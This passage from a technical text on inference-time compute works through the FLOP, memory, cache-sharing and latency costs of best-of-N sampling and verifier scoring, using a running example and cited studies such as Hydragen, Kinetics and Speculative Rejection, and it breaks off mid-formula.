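Montgomery and colleagues compared discriminative and generative verifiers on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated the solutions. The discriminative verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and the generative verifier, Heimdall, had 32 billion. Their timings are for a single H100.

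| Work on 32 solutions | FLOPs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating them | 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,434 |
| Discriminative verifier | 4.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.66 |
| Generative verifier, one check each | 3.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Not reported |
| Generative verifier, two checks each | 6.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3,424 |

The discriminative verifier used 2.0% of the FLOPs of generation. This is far below the share in the running example, where the reward model is as large as the generator and reads every response in full. Here the verifier is 21 times smaller than the generator and reads only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it. Leaving out the reasoning also made its choices more accurate. The generative verifier used over 50% more FLOPs than generation, even with only one check per solution.

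The discriminative verifier takes only 0.1% of the time, less than its share of the FLOPs, because scoring is a compute-bound prefill pass while generation is mostly memory-bound. Dividing FLOPs by seconds gives about 250 trillion FLOPs per second for scoring and only 14 trillion for generation. The generative verifier lacks this advantage because it has to decode, and running two checks per solution took more than twice as long as writing the solutions. In the running example, the reward model uses 73% of the FLOPs but would take about a quarter of the time on an idle H100, with roughly 0.8 seconds for scoring and 2.4 for generation.

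With 32 solutions per problem, choosing the one that the discriminative verifier scored highest gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% of a majority vote. Montgomery and colleagues did better with hybrids that combine the two methods. One adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total, which gave 68.8%. Another averages those scores and penalises answers that few solutions support, which gave 69.1%. The FLOPs are the same in every case, because the hybrids only do a little extra work on scores that already exist.

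With two checks per solution, the most favourable setting for the generative verifier, the hybrids were better below 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs or 22.5 minutes per problem, and the generative verifier was better above that. By the FLOP counts in the table, 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs is enough for about 34 solutions with discriminative scoring, or about nine with two generative checks each. With one check per solution, the hybrids were better for every number of solutions up to 128.

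The largest reported advantage, 15.3 percentage points at 13.8 minutes, is weak evidence of the two verifiers' relative quality. According to the paper's timings, the generative verifier only has time to check one solution twice in 13.8 minutes, so it has nothing to choose between, while the other verifier can score 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes the generative verifier can check about four solutions, and the gap shrinks to 2.8 points.

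These thresholds also apply to problems with a definite final answer. Two helpful replies to a request for advice rarely match word for word, so a hybrid can't count how many responses agree. The FLOP figures are more likely than the accuracy figures to hold for open-ended alignment tasks.

A system can also combine the two kinds of scorer. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* studies systems that score every candidate using little compute and run a more intensive check, such as hidden tests on a program, only on selected ones. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues instead train one generative verifier with a fast mode and a slow mode. In both cases, the average FLOPs per candidate depend on how often the system uses the more intensive check, so a FLOP count has to include that frequency.

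### Why scoring's share varies so much

Scoring's share of the total FLOPs depends on how large the scorer is, how much it reads and how much compute generation uses. Fadeeva and colleagues give an example where scoring dominates, with a generator of 1.5 billion parameters and a verifier of 7 billion. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, a majority vote over 25 solutions used 14,778 generated tokens per problem and an estimated 44.6 trillion FLOPs. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores used 14,791 generated tokens but 253.1 trillion FLOPs. Comparing the two methods by generated tokens alone would miss this 5.7-fold difference in FLOPs.

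Generating and scoring five solutions took 52.0 trillion FLOPs, slightly more than generating 25 without scoring them. The five scored solutions did better on the mathematics benchmark (78.0% against 76.5%) but worse on average over five benchmarks (54.5% against 56.2%). The verifier's training data came from the mathematics benchmark, which may explain the better result there. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a scorer with about 19 million parameters that takes the generator's internal states as input. It added only about 1% to the FLOPs of a 25-solution vote.

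At the other extreme, *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes nearly all the time in a system for preference alignment. The method looks for answers that are unlikely to divide opinion. A reward model scores each of 16 candidates along with several reworded copies, and the method treats large differences between those scores as a sign that people would disagree. Without any copies, a request took 9.49 seconds, 99.7% of it spent on generation. With 16 copies, it took 9.82 seconds, with 96.5% spent on generation and 3.2% on the extra scoring.

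These shares seem too small under the 2P estimate. The candidates in the main experiments average about 315 tokens, and the reward model has 8 billion parameters. Reading 16 such answers takes 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs, or 0.16 seconds on the H100 of the running example, but Zou and colleagues' figures imply only 0.03 seconds. Reading sixteen copies of every candidate would take about 2.6 seconds, but the reported share amounts to 0.3 seconds. The timed run may have scored fewer texts than the full method requires. Scoring all of them at the H100's rate would have taken more than a fifth of the total time.

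When generating an image takes less compute, scoring it accounts for a larger share of the total. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, used a model that produces an image in a single step, where older models take many. Their standard verifier needs a finished image of each candidate, which it encodes again before a language model judges it. The replacement reads the generator's internal data partway through, so the generator doesn't have to finish the images that are rejected.

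| | Standard verifier | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, time | 1,108 ms | 565 ms |
| Best-of-4, FLOPs | 55.1 trillion | 22.5 trillion |
| Best-of-6, time | 1,662 ms | 767 ms |
| Best-of-6, FLOPs | 81.8 trillion | 33.8 trillion |

Changing the verifier thus cut the total time roughly in half. Some of the saving comes from the generator, because the losing candidates also skip its remaining layers. The 63.3% reduction that Bucciarelli and colleagues emphasise is in the time per candidate, which fell from 277 milliseconds to 102. The totals for best-of-4 and best-of-6 are about 160 milliseconds longer than the candidates alone would take, which is consistent with the time needed to finish the winning image once. The researchers also observe that most studies in their field count only the generator's steps and leave out the verifier, which distorts the total much more with a one-step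 generator than with a slow one.

### Common errors in FLOP counts

A fixed FLOP count per score is accurate only for the response length at which it was measured. If responses in the running example grew from 500 tokens to 2,000, the reward model would process 48,000 tokens instead of 24,000, or 33,000 instead of 9,000 with a shared prompt. A fixed count leaves out this extra compute for methods that produce longer responses. A scorer may also skip most of what the generator wrote, as in Montgomery and colleagues' system, and counting every generated token would then overestimate its compute.

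Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model overstates its FLOPs, because each token uses only some of them. A generator with 64 billion parameters that used 8 billion per token would need the same FLOPs per token as the generator in the running example, but a count based on all 64 billion would be eight times too high. That count would also make scoring with a dense 8-billion-parameter reward model appear to take an eighth as many FLOPs per token as generation, when the two take the same number. All 64 billion parameters would still need to be held in memory, taking up 128 GB.

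A third error is to report the FLOPs of an efficient implementation that nobody ran. Fadeeva and colleagues propose a method that uses two verifiers with 7 billion parameters each. The verifiers have identical weights in the first 24 of their 28 layers, so a program could run those layers once for both. Fadeeva and colleagues assume such a program in their estimate, so they count 8 billion verifier parameters instead of 14 billion and get 290 trillion FLOPs per mathematics problem for one setting. They state clearly that their software ran the verifiers separately and that the figure is an estimate.

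Counting both verifiers in full raises the total to about 474 trillion FLOPs. At that setting, the method solved 81.1% of the problems, compared with 80.5% for the scored vote over 25 solutions. This small gain takes 15% more arithmetic than the scored vote if the verifiers share computation, and 87% more if they run separately. Sharing would also require both verifiers to process the same tokens and reuse the same stored keys and values, which identical weights alone don't guarantee.

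## Counting memory and shared prefixes

For best-of-16 in the running example, the generator's weights and caches take up about 17 GB, but generating the answers moves more than 8 TB because each decode step reads the weights and caches again. The space they take up determines how many candidates fit on the GPU, while the memory traffic largely determines how fast the GPU can generate them. A technique that reduces one may hardly change the other.

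### The size of the cache

For each token, the KV cache takes up

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a KV head is one set of keys and values. For the running example, 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 gives 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a MiB is 1,024 KiB).

| | Tokens stored | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 188 MiB |
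| Best-of-16, one copy of the prompt | 1,000 + 16 × 500 = 9,000 | 1,125 MiB |
| Best-of-16, sixteen copies of the prompt | 16 × 1,500 = 24,000 | 3,000 MiB |

Parameter count doesn't reliably predict cache size. Llama 2 13B has 1.6 times as many parameters as the running example, but by Singh's figures it needs six times as much cache per token, 0.82 MB, because it has 40 layers and 40 KV heads.

Keeping one copy of the prompt saves 62.5% of the cache here because the prompt is twice as long as each response. If each response had 16,000 tokens, as reasoning models often produce, removing the same fifteen duplicate prompts would save only 5.5%.

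A reward model doesn't have to keep a cache in addition to its 16 GB of weights, because a single scoring pass needs each layer's keys and values only while computing that layer. Software may keep them anyway, to reuse the prompt or score a longer version of the same text later. For sixteen responses sharing one copy of the prompt, this cache takes up to another 1,125 MiB.

With both models loaded, an 80 GB GPU has 48 GB left. If we ignore working space, this is enough for about 730 finished candidates that share one copy of the prompt, or 244 with a separate copy each. Memory doesn't limit best-of-16 at these lengths, but does limit much larger values of N.

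### Storing a prefix once

Early serving software reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, large enough for the longest response it might produce. Much of that space stayed empty, and requests couldn't share any of it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) found that as little as 20.4% of the cache memory in such systems held useful data. The paper introduced PagedAttention and the serving software vLLM, which divide the cache into small blocks that can be anywhere in memory. A table for each sequence lists its blocks in order.

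Several candidates can then share a prompt by listing the same blocks. vLLM counts how many sequences use each block. Before a candidate writes to a shared block, vLLM copies the block for that candidate, a technique called copy-on-write.

With blocks of 16 tokens, a common size, the prompt in the running example fills 62 blocks and half of another. All sixteen candidates share the 62 full blocks. Each candidate ends up with its own copy of the half-filled block, where its response begins, and 31 more blocks for the rest of its response. The total is 62 + 16 × 32 = 574 blocks of 2 MiB each, or 1,148 MiB, only 2% above the figure in the table.

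*SGLang* (2023) describes RadixAttention, which extends this sharing to requests that arrive at different times. RadixAttention keeps caches after a request ends and arranges them in a radix tree, where texts with the same beginning share a path. A new request reuses the longest matching path and runs prefill only on the rest. When memory runs short, the software deletes the least recently used leaves first.

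Reusing a stored prefix also avoids the computation needed to process it again. *RKSC* (2026) timed this on five models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, with a prefix of about 1,024 tokens. Sharing the prefix was faster than recomputing it with as few as two branches, and with eight branches it saved between 445 and 627 milliseconds per problem.

### Reading a prefix once

The GPU may read the prompt several times per step even if memory holds only one copy. With ordinary PagedAttention, the kernel (the program that performs attention on the GPU) fetches the prompt's keys and values separately for each candidate, even when all the candidates point to the same blocks. In *Hydragen*, Juravsky, Brown and colleagues (2024) identified these repeated reads and wrote an attention method that avoids them.

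Hydragen computes attention over the prefix and over each candidate's own text separately. Attention produces a weighted average of values, with weights that add up to 1. The two partial results, o<sub>1</sub> and o<sub>2</sub>, each have their own total weight before this scaling, Z<sub>1</sub> and Z<sub>2</sub>. The full result is

(Z<sub>1</sub>o<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub>o<sub>2</sub>) / (Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub>).

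Computing attention over the shared prefix separately from attention over each candidate's own text doesn't change the model's output, apart from rounding. The GPU can then read each of the prefix's keys and values once and use it for every candidate in the batch. It still has to read the cache for each candidate's own text separately, because those texts differ.

In the running example, a candidate's cache holds 1,250 tokens on average over the 500 steps, 1,000 from the prompt and 250 from the response.

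| Traffic while writing 16 responses | Prompt read 16 times per step | Prompt read once per step |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's weights | 8.0 TB | 8.0 TB |
| Prompt cache | 1.05 TB | 0.07 TB |
| Response caches | 0.26 TB | 0.26 TB |
| Total | 9.3 TB | 8.3 TB |

Reading the prompt once removes three quarters of the cache traffic but only about 11% of total memory traffic, because most of that traffic comes from reading the weights. Juravsky and colleagues likewise found little difference between methods at small batch sizes.

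Hydragen's largest gains came from large batches and long prefixes. In one test, CodeLlama-13b, a programming model with a cache as large as Llama 2 13B's, ran on eight A100 GPUs with 1,024 sequences at a time. As the shared prefix grew from about 1,000 tokens to 16,000, vLLM's output fell from just under 5,000 tokens per second to less than 500. Hydragen lost less than 15% of its speed and was up to 32 times faster than vLLM. Reading a 16,000-token prefix separately for every sequence would move about 13.6 TB per step, compared with 13 GB for reading it once. Hydragen's advantage shrinks as responses grow, because their separate caches make up more of the traffic.

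vLLM later gained a similar method, cascade attention. In the first version, which WoosukKwon (2024) contributed, it ran only when every request in progress shared the prefix. One unrelated user in the batch was enough to switch it off. Cho (2025), in a blog post about a suspected bug in cascade attention, quotes vLLM documentation according to which the software uses it only when a built-in rule predicts a benefit. A cost estimate that assumes one read per step should therefore state which kernel ran and what else was in the batch.

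### When sharing fails

A reward model can't use the generator's cache, even if the two have the same shape and process the same text, because their different weights produce different keys and values. *KV-Rescue* (2026) describes a system in which a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter helper each propose reasoning steps, and a process reward model chooses between them. When the reward model chooses the helper's step, the generator must still process that step in its own pass before continuing.

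Within one model, texts must match from the first token to share cache entries. Each key or value depends on everything before it, so, as *Context Language Models* (2026) explains, reuse in SGLang's tree stops at the first token that differs. A reward model can therefore reuse the prompt's entries across candidates if the scoring template puts the prompt first, but not if it starts with a candidate's label, such as "Response 7". *Context Language Models* also describes a patch that reuses cache entries after an edited passage. Those entries were computed from the old text, so the result is approximate, unlike with ordinary prefix sharing.

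The cache may also be gone by the time a request needs it. When vLLM runs out of blocks, it pauses some sequences and either moves their caches to main memory or deletes them. To resume a sequence after deletion, it processes the prompt and the tokens already generated in one prefill pass. This is much faster than generating the tokens again, but it repeats arithmetic that a simple FLOP count includes only once. In the running example, restoring the prompt alone takes another 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs.

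### Combining arithmetic and traffic in one number

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, proposed a unit that includes both arithmetic and memory traffic. They call it equivalent FLOPs, or eFLOPs:

eFLOPs = FLOPs + I × bytes read.

I is the number of FLOPs a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte, about 149 for the H100 in the running example. Multiplying the number of bytes read by I gives the number of FLOPs the chip could have performed in the same time.

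The full formula has five terms. N is the number of samples, P the number of active parameters, L<sub>in</sub> the length of the prompt and L<sub>out</sub> the length of each response. D is how many numbers the cache stores per token, 65,536 in the running example, and r is the number of attention heads that share each set of keys and values, here four. The last two columns apply the formula to the running example with N = 16, first with its usual response length and then with responses of 16,000 tokens.

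| Term | What it counts | 500 tokens, trillions | 16,000 tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2NPL<sub>out</sub> | Arithmetic with the weights | 128 | 4,100 |
| 2rNL<sub>in</sub>DL<sub>out</sub> | Attention arithmetic on the prompt | 4 | 130 |
| rNDL<sub>out</sub><sup>2</sup> | Attention arithmetic on the responses | 1 | 1,070 |
| 2IL<sub>in</sub>DL<sub>out</sub> | Reading the prompt's cache | 10 | 310 |
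| INDL<sub>out</sub><sup>2</sup> | Reading the responses' caches | 39 | 40,100 |
| Total | | 182 | 45,700 |

The fourth term has no N because the formula assumes all samples share one read of the prompt at each step, as in Hydragen. The squared terms arise because every new token attends to all the response tokens before it, so doubling the length doubles both the number of steps and the average amount read per step. Making the responses 32 times longer multiplies the total by about 250. Attention and cache reads make up 30% of the total for the short responses and 91% for the long ones.

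### What Kinetics found

Sadhukhan and colleagues used this formula, with figures for Nvidia's B200 chip, to compare Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and programming. For each budget, they looked for the model that solved the most problems, either by reasoning for longer or by making more attempts.

A small model with many attempts often looked like the best choice under a plain FLOP count, but usually not under eFLOPs. Below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was a better use of extra computation than more attempts or longer reasoning. From 14 billion upwards, more attempts became worthwhile until their benefit levelled off. Choosing by eFLOPs reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

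Small models do badly on this measure because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of weights but needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has over fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB of cache for the same number of tokens. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times as large. When cache reads dominate, generating a token with a small model therefore takes far more resources than its parameter count suggests. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion-parameter model takes the same resources as generating 24,000 with the 4-billion-parameter model when only the weights are counted, but the same as generating 9,000 when the squared cache term dominates.

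The 14-billion-parameter threshold doesn't apply to every model family. It was 7 billion for the versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The 7-billion-parameter model in that series has an unusually small cache, which takes 1.75 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3-8B. The threshold also depends on the unit. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) compares accuracy with memory footprint and finds that parallel sampling improves the trade-off only for models whose effective size is larger than 4 billion parameters at 8 bits each.

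Sadhukhan and colleagues found that with sparse attention, in which each new token reads only selected parts of the cache, small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets.

### How far the assumptions hold

The eFLOPs formula leaves out reading the weights, on the assumption that a large batch spreads this over many sequences. On an otherwise idle GPU, best-of-16 with 500-token responses reads 8 TB of weights, equivalent to about 1,190 trillion FLOPs, or 6.5 times the total in the table. Even with 16,000-token responses, the omitted reads would add 84%. They also grow in proportion to the parameter count, so leaving them out favours large models. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may suit local use better for this reason.

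Memory capacity can also rule out the large batch. A 16,000-token response in the running example needs 2.1 GB of cache, so an H100 holding only the generator has room for about 30 such responses. With 30 sequences, the weights would still account for about a third of the memory traffic. The assumption becomes accurate only when a service spreads the model over many GPUs.

The experiments also used far longer responses than most alignment studies, averaging 14,000 to 16,000 tokens in the repeated-sampling tests. At 500 tokens, arithmetic with the weights makes up 70% of the eFLOPs, and a plain FLOP count is a reasonable approximation on a busy server.

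Those tests counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which assumes perfect selection that takes no compute. A real reward model would sometimes choose a wrong answer, so extra attempts would help less, and running it would take additional compute. In the running example, a reward model that rereads the prompt for each response needs 384 trillion FLOPs, twice the table's total for short responses. For 16,000-token responses, scoring would add about 12%. Both effects weaken the case for methods that rely on many attempts. They strengthen the warning about small models and make the advice to use more compute on attempts with models above 14 billion parameters less certain, especially for open-ended requests where no program can check the answer.

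### How memory can set N

Speculative Rejection, an early method for making best-of-N more efficient, uses the GPU's memory limit to determine when to discard candidates. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, observed that ordinary best-of-N leaves much of the memory empty at first, because caches start small and grow with the responses. One H100 could hold 120 full-length candidates in their experiments, but thousands of short partial responses.

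Speculative rejection starts generating more responses than memory could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, it scores the partial responses with the reward model and deletes a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. The rest continue until memory fills again or they finish. This works only if early scores predict final ones. In one test with 1,000 responses, an ideal score cutoff applied after 256 tokens would have kept the response with the highest final score and avoided generating 85.5% of the tokens. No one knows that cutoff in advance, so the method can delete the best response.

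In the running example, with 48 GB free and half the candidates deleted each time, the process could go as follows:

| Candidates | Response length when memory fills or writing ends | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 100 tokens | 47 GB |
| 1,800 | 200 tokens | 47 GB |
| 900 | 400 tokens | 47 GB |
| 450 | 500 tokens | 30 GB |

The starting pool is about five times the 730 candidates that could all be generated to full length at once. The generator produces 765,000 tokens, against 1.8 million for ordinary best-of-3,600, but the reward model scores 6,750 texts instead of 3,600. If the reward model reprocesses the prompt for every text, it processes about 8.1 million tokens, and the whole procedure needs 22% more FLOPs than ordinary best-of-3,600. If it processes the prompt only once, the procedure needs 42% fewer. Speculative Rejection always reduces peak memory, but any saving in FLOPs depends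 on prefix sharing in the reward model.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. With Llama 3 8B and one of their reward models, the method achieved a reward on one GPU that best-of-N would need 16 to 32 GPUs to match at similar latency. The gain was smaller for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B, whose shorter responses triggered fewer rounds of deletion. Part of the speed advantage may come from the software, because the researchers compared their efficient implementation with the standard generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The limit of 120 also depends on response length and how the software stores the prompt, as the 730 in the running example shows.

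### Later pruning methods

Later work has applied the idea to long reasoning, where far fewer candidates are enough for the caches to fill memory. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) scores each reasoning step after its first few tokens. It generates those tokens in a large batch, then uses a smaller batch to complete the steps it keeps.

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward model with a two-layer network that scores the generator's internal state. This avoids storing 16 GB of extra weights and processing the text a second time. The paper's method, STEP, deletes the response with the lowest average score whenever the cache fills the GPU's memory. In one of the paper's tests without pruning, responses spent about 40% of the total time waiting for memory.

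STEP shows that token counts can be a poor guide to running time when memory is full. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, a majority vote took 2,259 seconds and used 1.69 million tokens. STEP took 891 seconds and used 0.99 million tokens, with slightly higher accuracy. DeepConf, which stops responses when the model's confidence is low, used fewer tokens than STEP (0.92 million) but took 1,475 seconds. STEP saved less time when responses were shorter. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it cut the time by 53% on AIME but by only 12% on science questions, where responses were less than half as long.

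Permanently deleting candidates leaves more of the GPU idle as the pool shrinks. Gambit, the method introduced in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), fills the freed places with new continuations of the best partial responses. These continuations share their parents' caches. In a test with 256 responses, ordinary parallel sampling ran out of cache space, and queueing made it take about three times as long. With Gambit, queueing added only about 10% to the running time.

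## Measuring latency on idle and busy servers

In the running example, best-of-16 takes 15% to 66% longer than a single response on an idle H100, although it needs 12 to 32 times the FLOPs, because the extra candidates use capacity that a single response leaves empty. On a full server, other users' requests would have used that capacity, so best-of-16 takes 9 to 27 times as much GPU time as a single response.

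### The roofline estimate

The running example's timings take the larger of the transfer time and the arithmetic time, which engineers call a roofline estimate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, write it as

T ≈ max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, FLOPs / arithmetic speed).

Transfer and arithmetic overlap less well between operations than within one, because each operation needs the previous one's output. For a large batch, where multiplying by the weight matrices is compute-bound and attention is still memory-bound, a careful estimate therefore applies the formula to each operation and adds the results.

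The number of bytes depends on the precision of the weights. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) makes a roofline estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 with 8-bit weights, which the GPU can read in half the time of 16-bit weights. The paper's method generates several tokens per pass, and it estimates that a pass over a block of 16 tokens takes at most a few percent longer than a pass over one. Measured times also rise slowly at first. In *BASTION* (2026), Oh, Cao and colleagues had a model check many proposed tokens in a single pass. Checking 32 tokens took 22.0 milliseconds and checking 1,024 took 55.9, so 32 times as many tokens took 2.5 times as long.

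### The critical path of best-of-16

The critical path is the longest chain of work in which each step can't start until the previous one finishes. For a single response, it is one prefill pass and 500 decode steps. Best-of-16 adds a scoring pass at the end, because the reward model can't score a response until the generator has finished it. The other fifteen candidates don't lengthen the chain, since the generator produces all sixteen in the same decode steps. With enough GPUs to score every candidate at once, best-of-16 would take about 2.5 seconds, almost the same as a single response.

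On one GPU, the extra work also competes for the hardware. Reading the weights 500 times takes 2.39 seconds in every case, and the rest depends on how much the software shares:

| | Reading the prompt | Decoding | Scoring | Total | Compared with one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.03 s | 2.41 s | None | 2.44 s | 1 |
| Best-of-16, everything shared | 0.03 s | 2.49 s | 0.29 s | 2.81 s | 1.15 times |
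| The same, but the GPU reads the prompt's cache separately for each candidate | 0.03 s | 2.78 s | 0.29 s | 3.10 s | 1.27 times |
| The same, and the reward model also processes the prompt 16 times | 0.03 s | 2.78 s | 0.77 s | 3.58 s | 1.46 times |
| The same, and the generator also processes the prompt 16 times | 0.51 s | 2.78 s | 0.77 s | 4.06 s | 1.66 times |

The third row is for software that stores the prompt once but reads it with ordinary PagedAttention. With this software, using 12 times the FLOPs makes the wait about 1.3 times as long.

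The wait grows gradually with N. If the software shares all work on the prompt among the candidates, each further candidate adds about 21 milliseconds, and the wait doubles from that of a single response at about 115 candidates. It doubles at about 60 candidates if the software reads the prompt's cache separately for each one, and at about 34 if the reward model also processes the prompt again each time.

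The time to first token changes far more. With a single response, the first token can appear after the 32-millisecond prefill, and the rest follow at about 200 per second, much faster than people read. Best-of-16 can't stream its answer before selection, so the user sees nothing for about three seconds, roughly a hundred times the prefill time. This delay is what matters to a person in a chat window, but for a program that needs the complete answer before it can act, the relevant figure is still the factor of 1.3.

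### How close real software comes

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-sequence decode in PyTorch. On an H100, Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same shape as the models in the running example, ran at 30% of the roofline speed with 2,048 tokens of context. Each step took about 16 milliseconds instead of 4.9, so at that rate a 500-token response would take 8 seconds instead of 2.4. On an L4, a GPU with less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, the same model reached 78% of the roofline speed.

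Chen attributes the gap on the H100 to launch overhead. At each step, the CPU starts many small programs on the GPU one by one, and these launches take up a larger share of the step on a fast GPU. A feature called CUDA Graphs records the sequence once and replays it. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it made decode 1.26 times as fast on the H100 and 1.03 times as fast on the L4. This partly supports the explanation, but the replayed step still took 11.78 milliseconds on the H100, and moving the data should take about 4.6, so most of the gap must have other causes.

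The idealised timings are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting actual latency. A fixed overhead per step delays a batch of sixteen sequences no more than a single sequence, so it doesn't weaken the case for generating candidates together, but it adds more delay to methods that need more steps.

### More tokens in less time

Wang and colleagues found voting 1.6 times as fast as continuous reasoning when they tested the reasoning model s1.1-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model reached about 83% accuracy with roughly 2,500 tokens of continuous reasoning. A majority vote over parallel answers needed about 21,600 tokens for similar accuracy, nearly nine times as many, but the model generated tokens 16 times as fast when it produced answers in parallel.

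Adding parallel answers of a fixed length also raised accuracy. With 1,024-token answers, it rose from 75.0% to 79.4%, and the average time rose from 96.2 to 96.7 seconds. With 8,192-token answers, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 89.6% and the time from 419.5 to 428.0 seconds. The gains shrank as the number of answers grew, and at 64 answers the caches began to slow decoding slightly.

Speculative decoding uses the same spare arithmetic capacity to produce a single response faster. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens of the same response. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this cut the time for a 1,024-token answer from 96.2 to 55.5 seconds without reducing accuracy. Also generating answers in parallel raised accuracy to 82.3% and took 57.2 seconds. Pushing both techniques too far made decoding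 compute-bound, and the advantage disappeared.

*Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* argues that the most compute-efficient method isn't always the best for the system that runs it. Wang and colleagues limit their own conclusion to phones, personal computers and workstations. They write that on a large server with hundreds or thousands of simultaneous requests, arithmetic is the main bottleneck and token count is a reasonable measure of the budget.

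### Where free parallelism ends

Montgomery and colleagues timed their 32-billion-parameter model on a single H100 with vLLM. It took 273 seconds to write one solution to a competition problem and 288 seconds to write four. Eight solutions took 448 seconds, and from there the time grew almost in proportion to the number of solutions. The caches probably no longer fitted in memory, so some solutions had to wait for others to finish.

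This explanation depends on how much memory the weights left free. Montgomery and colleagues don't state the weights' precision, but we can check it against their other figures. Their FLOP count implies about 10,700 tokens per solution, so generating the single solution took about 25.5 milliseconds per token. At 16 bits, the weights take up 64 GB, and reading them along with the cache takes at least 19.5 milliseconds per token. That would put vLLM at about three quarters of the roofline speed, which is plausible. With 8-bit weights, vLLM would have reached only about 40% of the roofline speed.

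If the weights were 16-bit, at most 16 GB remained for caches. The model needs about 0.26 MB of cache per token, twice as much as the running example, so each finished solution takes up about 2.8 GB. The third column below estimates how long the solutions would take if they all ran together, including the time to read the extra cache at each step.

| Solutions | Measured time | Estimate if all ran together | Cache at full length |
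|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 273 s | 2.8 GB |
| 2 | 277 s | 279 s | 5.6 GB |
| 4 | 288 s | 291 s | 11 GB |
| 8 | 448 s | 314 s | 22 GB |
| 16 | 783 s | 361 s | 45 GB |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 455 s | 90 GB |
| 128 | 5,514 s | 1,017 s | 359 GB |

The estimate is within 1% of the measurement up to four solutions and fails at eight, where the caches outgrow the 16 GB of available memory. Beyond that point, each additional solution adds about 42 seconds, which suggests that six or seven were running at a time. Since running solutions are half finished on average, their caches would take up 9 or 10 GB, leaving some room for working space.

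Other explanations fit the measurements less well. Arithmetic can't be the limit, because the GPU ran at only around 3% of its usable speed at 32 solutions. Waiting for the longest solution could account for part of the jump at eight solutions, but it can't explain the 20-fold increase in time between 1 and 128, because Montgomery and colleagues capped solutions at 16,000 tokens, about one and a half times the average. A run on two H100s would test the memory explanation directly. If memory is the limit, having 96 GB free for caches should move the bend to about 34 solutions.

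The running example is far from this limit, because its responses are short and its model is small.

### The same request on a full server

Once a server has enough requests to fill its batches, every extra candidate takes a place that another request could have used. The table below estimates what one 80 GB GPU can handle, assuming that caches reach full length, working space takes no memory and more than 150 sequences always run together. Single responses need only the generator in memory, while best-of-16 also needs the reward model.

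| | One response | Best-of-16, everything shared | Best-of-16, reward model and cache reads not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that fit at once | 325 | 40 | 40 |
| GPU time per request | 73 ms | 674 ms | 1,447 ms |
| Requests per second | 13.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The 73 milliseconds for a single response consist of 32 for the prompt, 16 for the arithmetic of 500 new tokens and 24 for reading the response's own cache. These add up to 72 because of rounding. The sum leaves out the time for reading the weights because, with so many sequences in the batch, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Best-of-16 with everything shared takes 32 milliseconds for the prompt, 256 for the new tokens, 98 for the cache reads and 288 for scoring.

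Best-of-16 with full sharing therefore takes 9 times the GPU time of a single response, and the factor is 20 in the last column. If the generator also processes and stores the prompt sixteen times, the factor rises to 27 and only 15 requests fit. These factors are close to the FLOP ratios of 12, 22 and 32, so FLOP counts predict relative GPU time fairly well on a full GPU, although they are very misleading on an idle one.

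At five requests per second, generating one response per request would keep one GPU about 36% busy. The same traffic would need at least four GPUs if every request used best-of-16. With fewer GPUs, requests would arrive faster than the server could finish them, and the queue would grow without limit.

Queues become long even before that point. *PonyTail* (2026), a study of slow responses in online services, notes that queueing delay dominates response time unless the system runs well below capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, where jobs arrive at random and a single server handles them one by one, the average delay before a job starts is

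ρ / (1 − ρ) × the average time per job,

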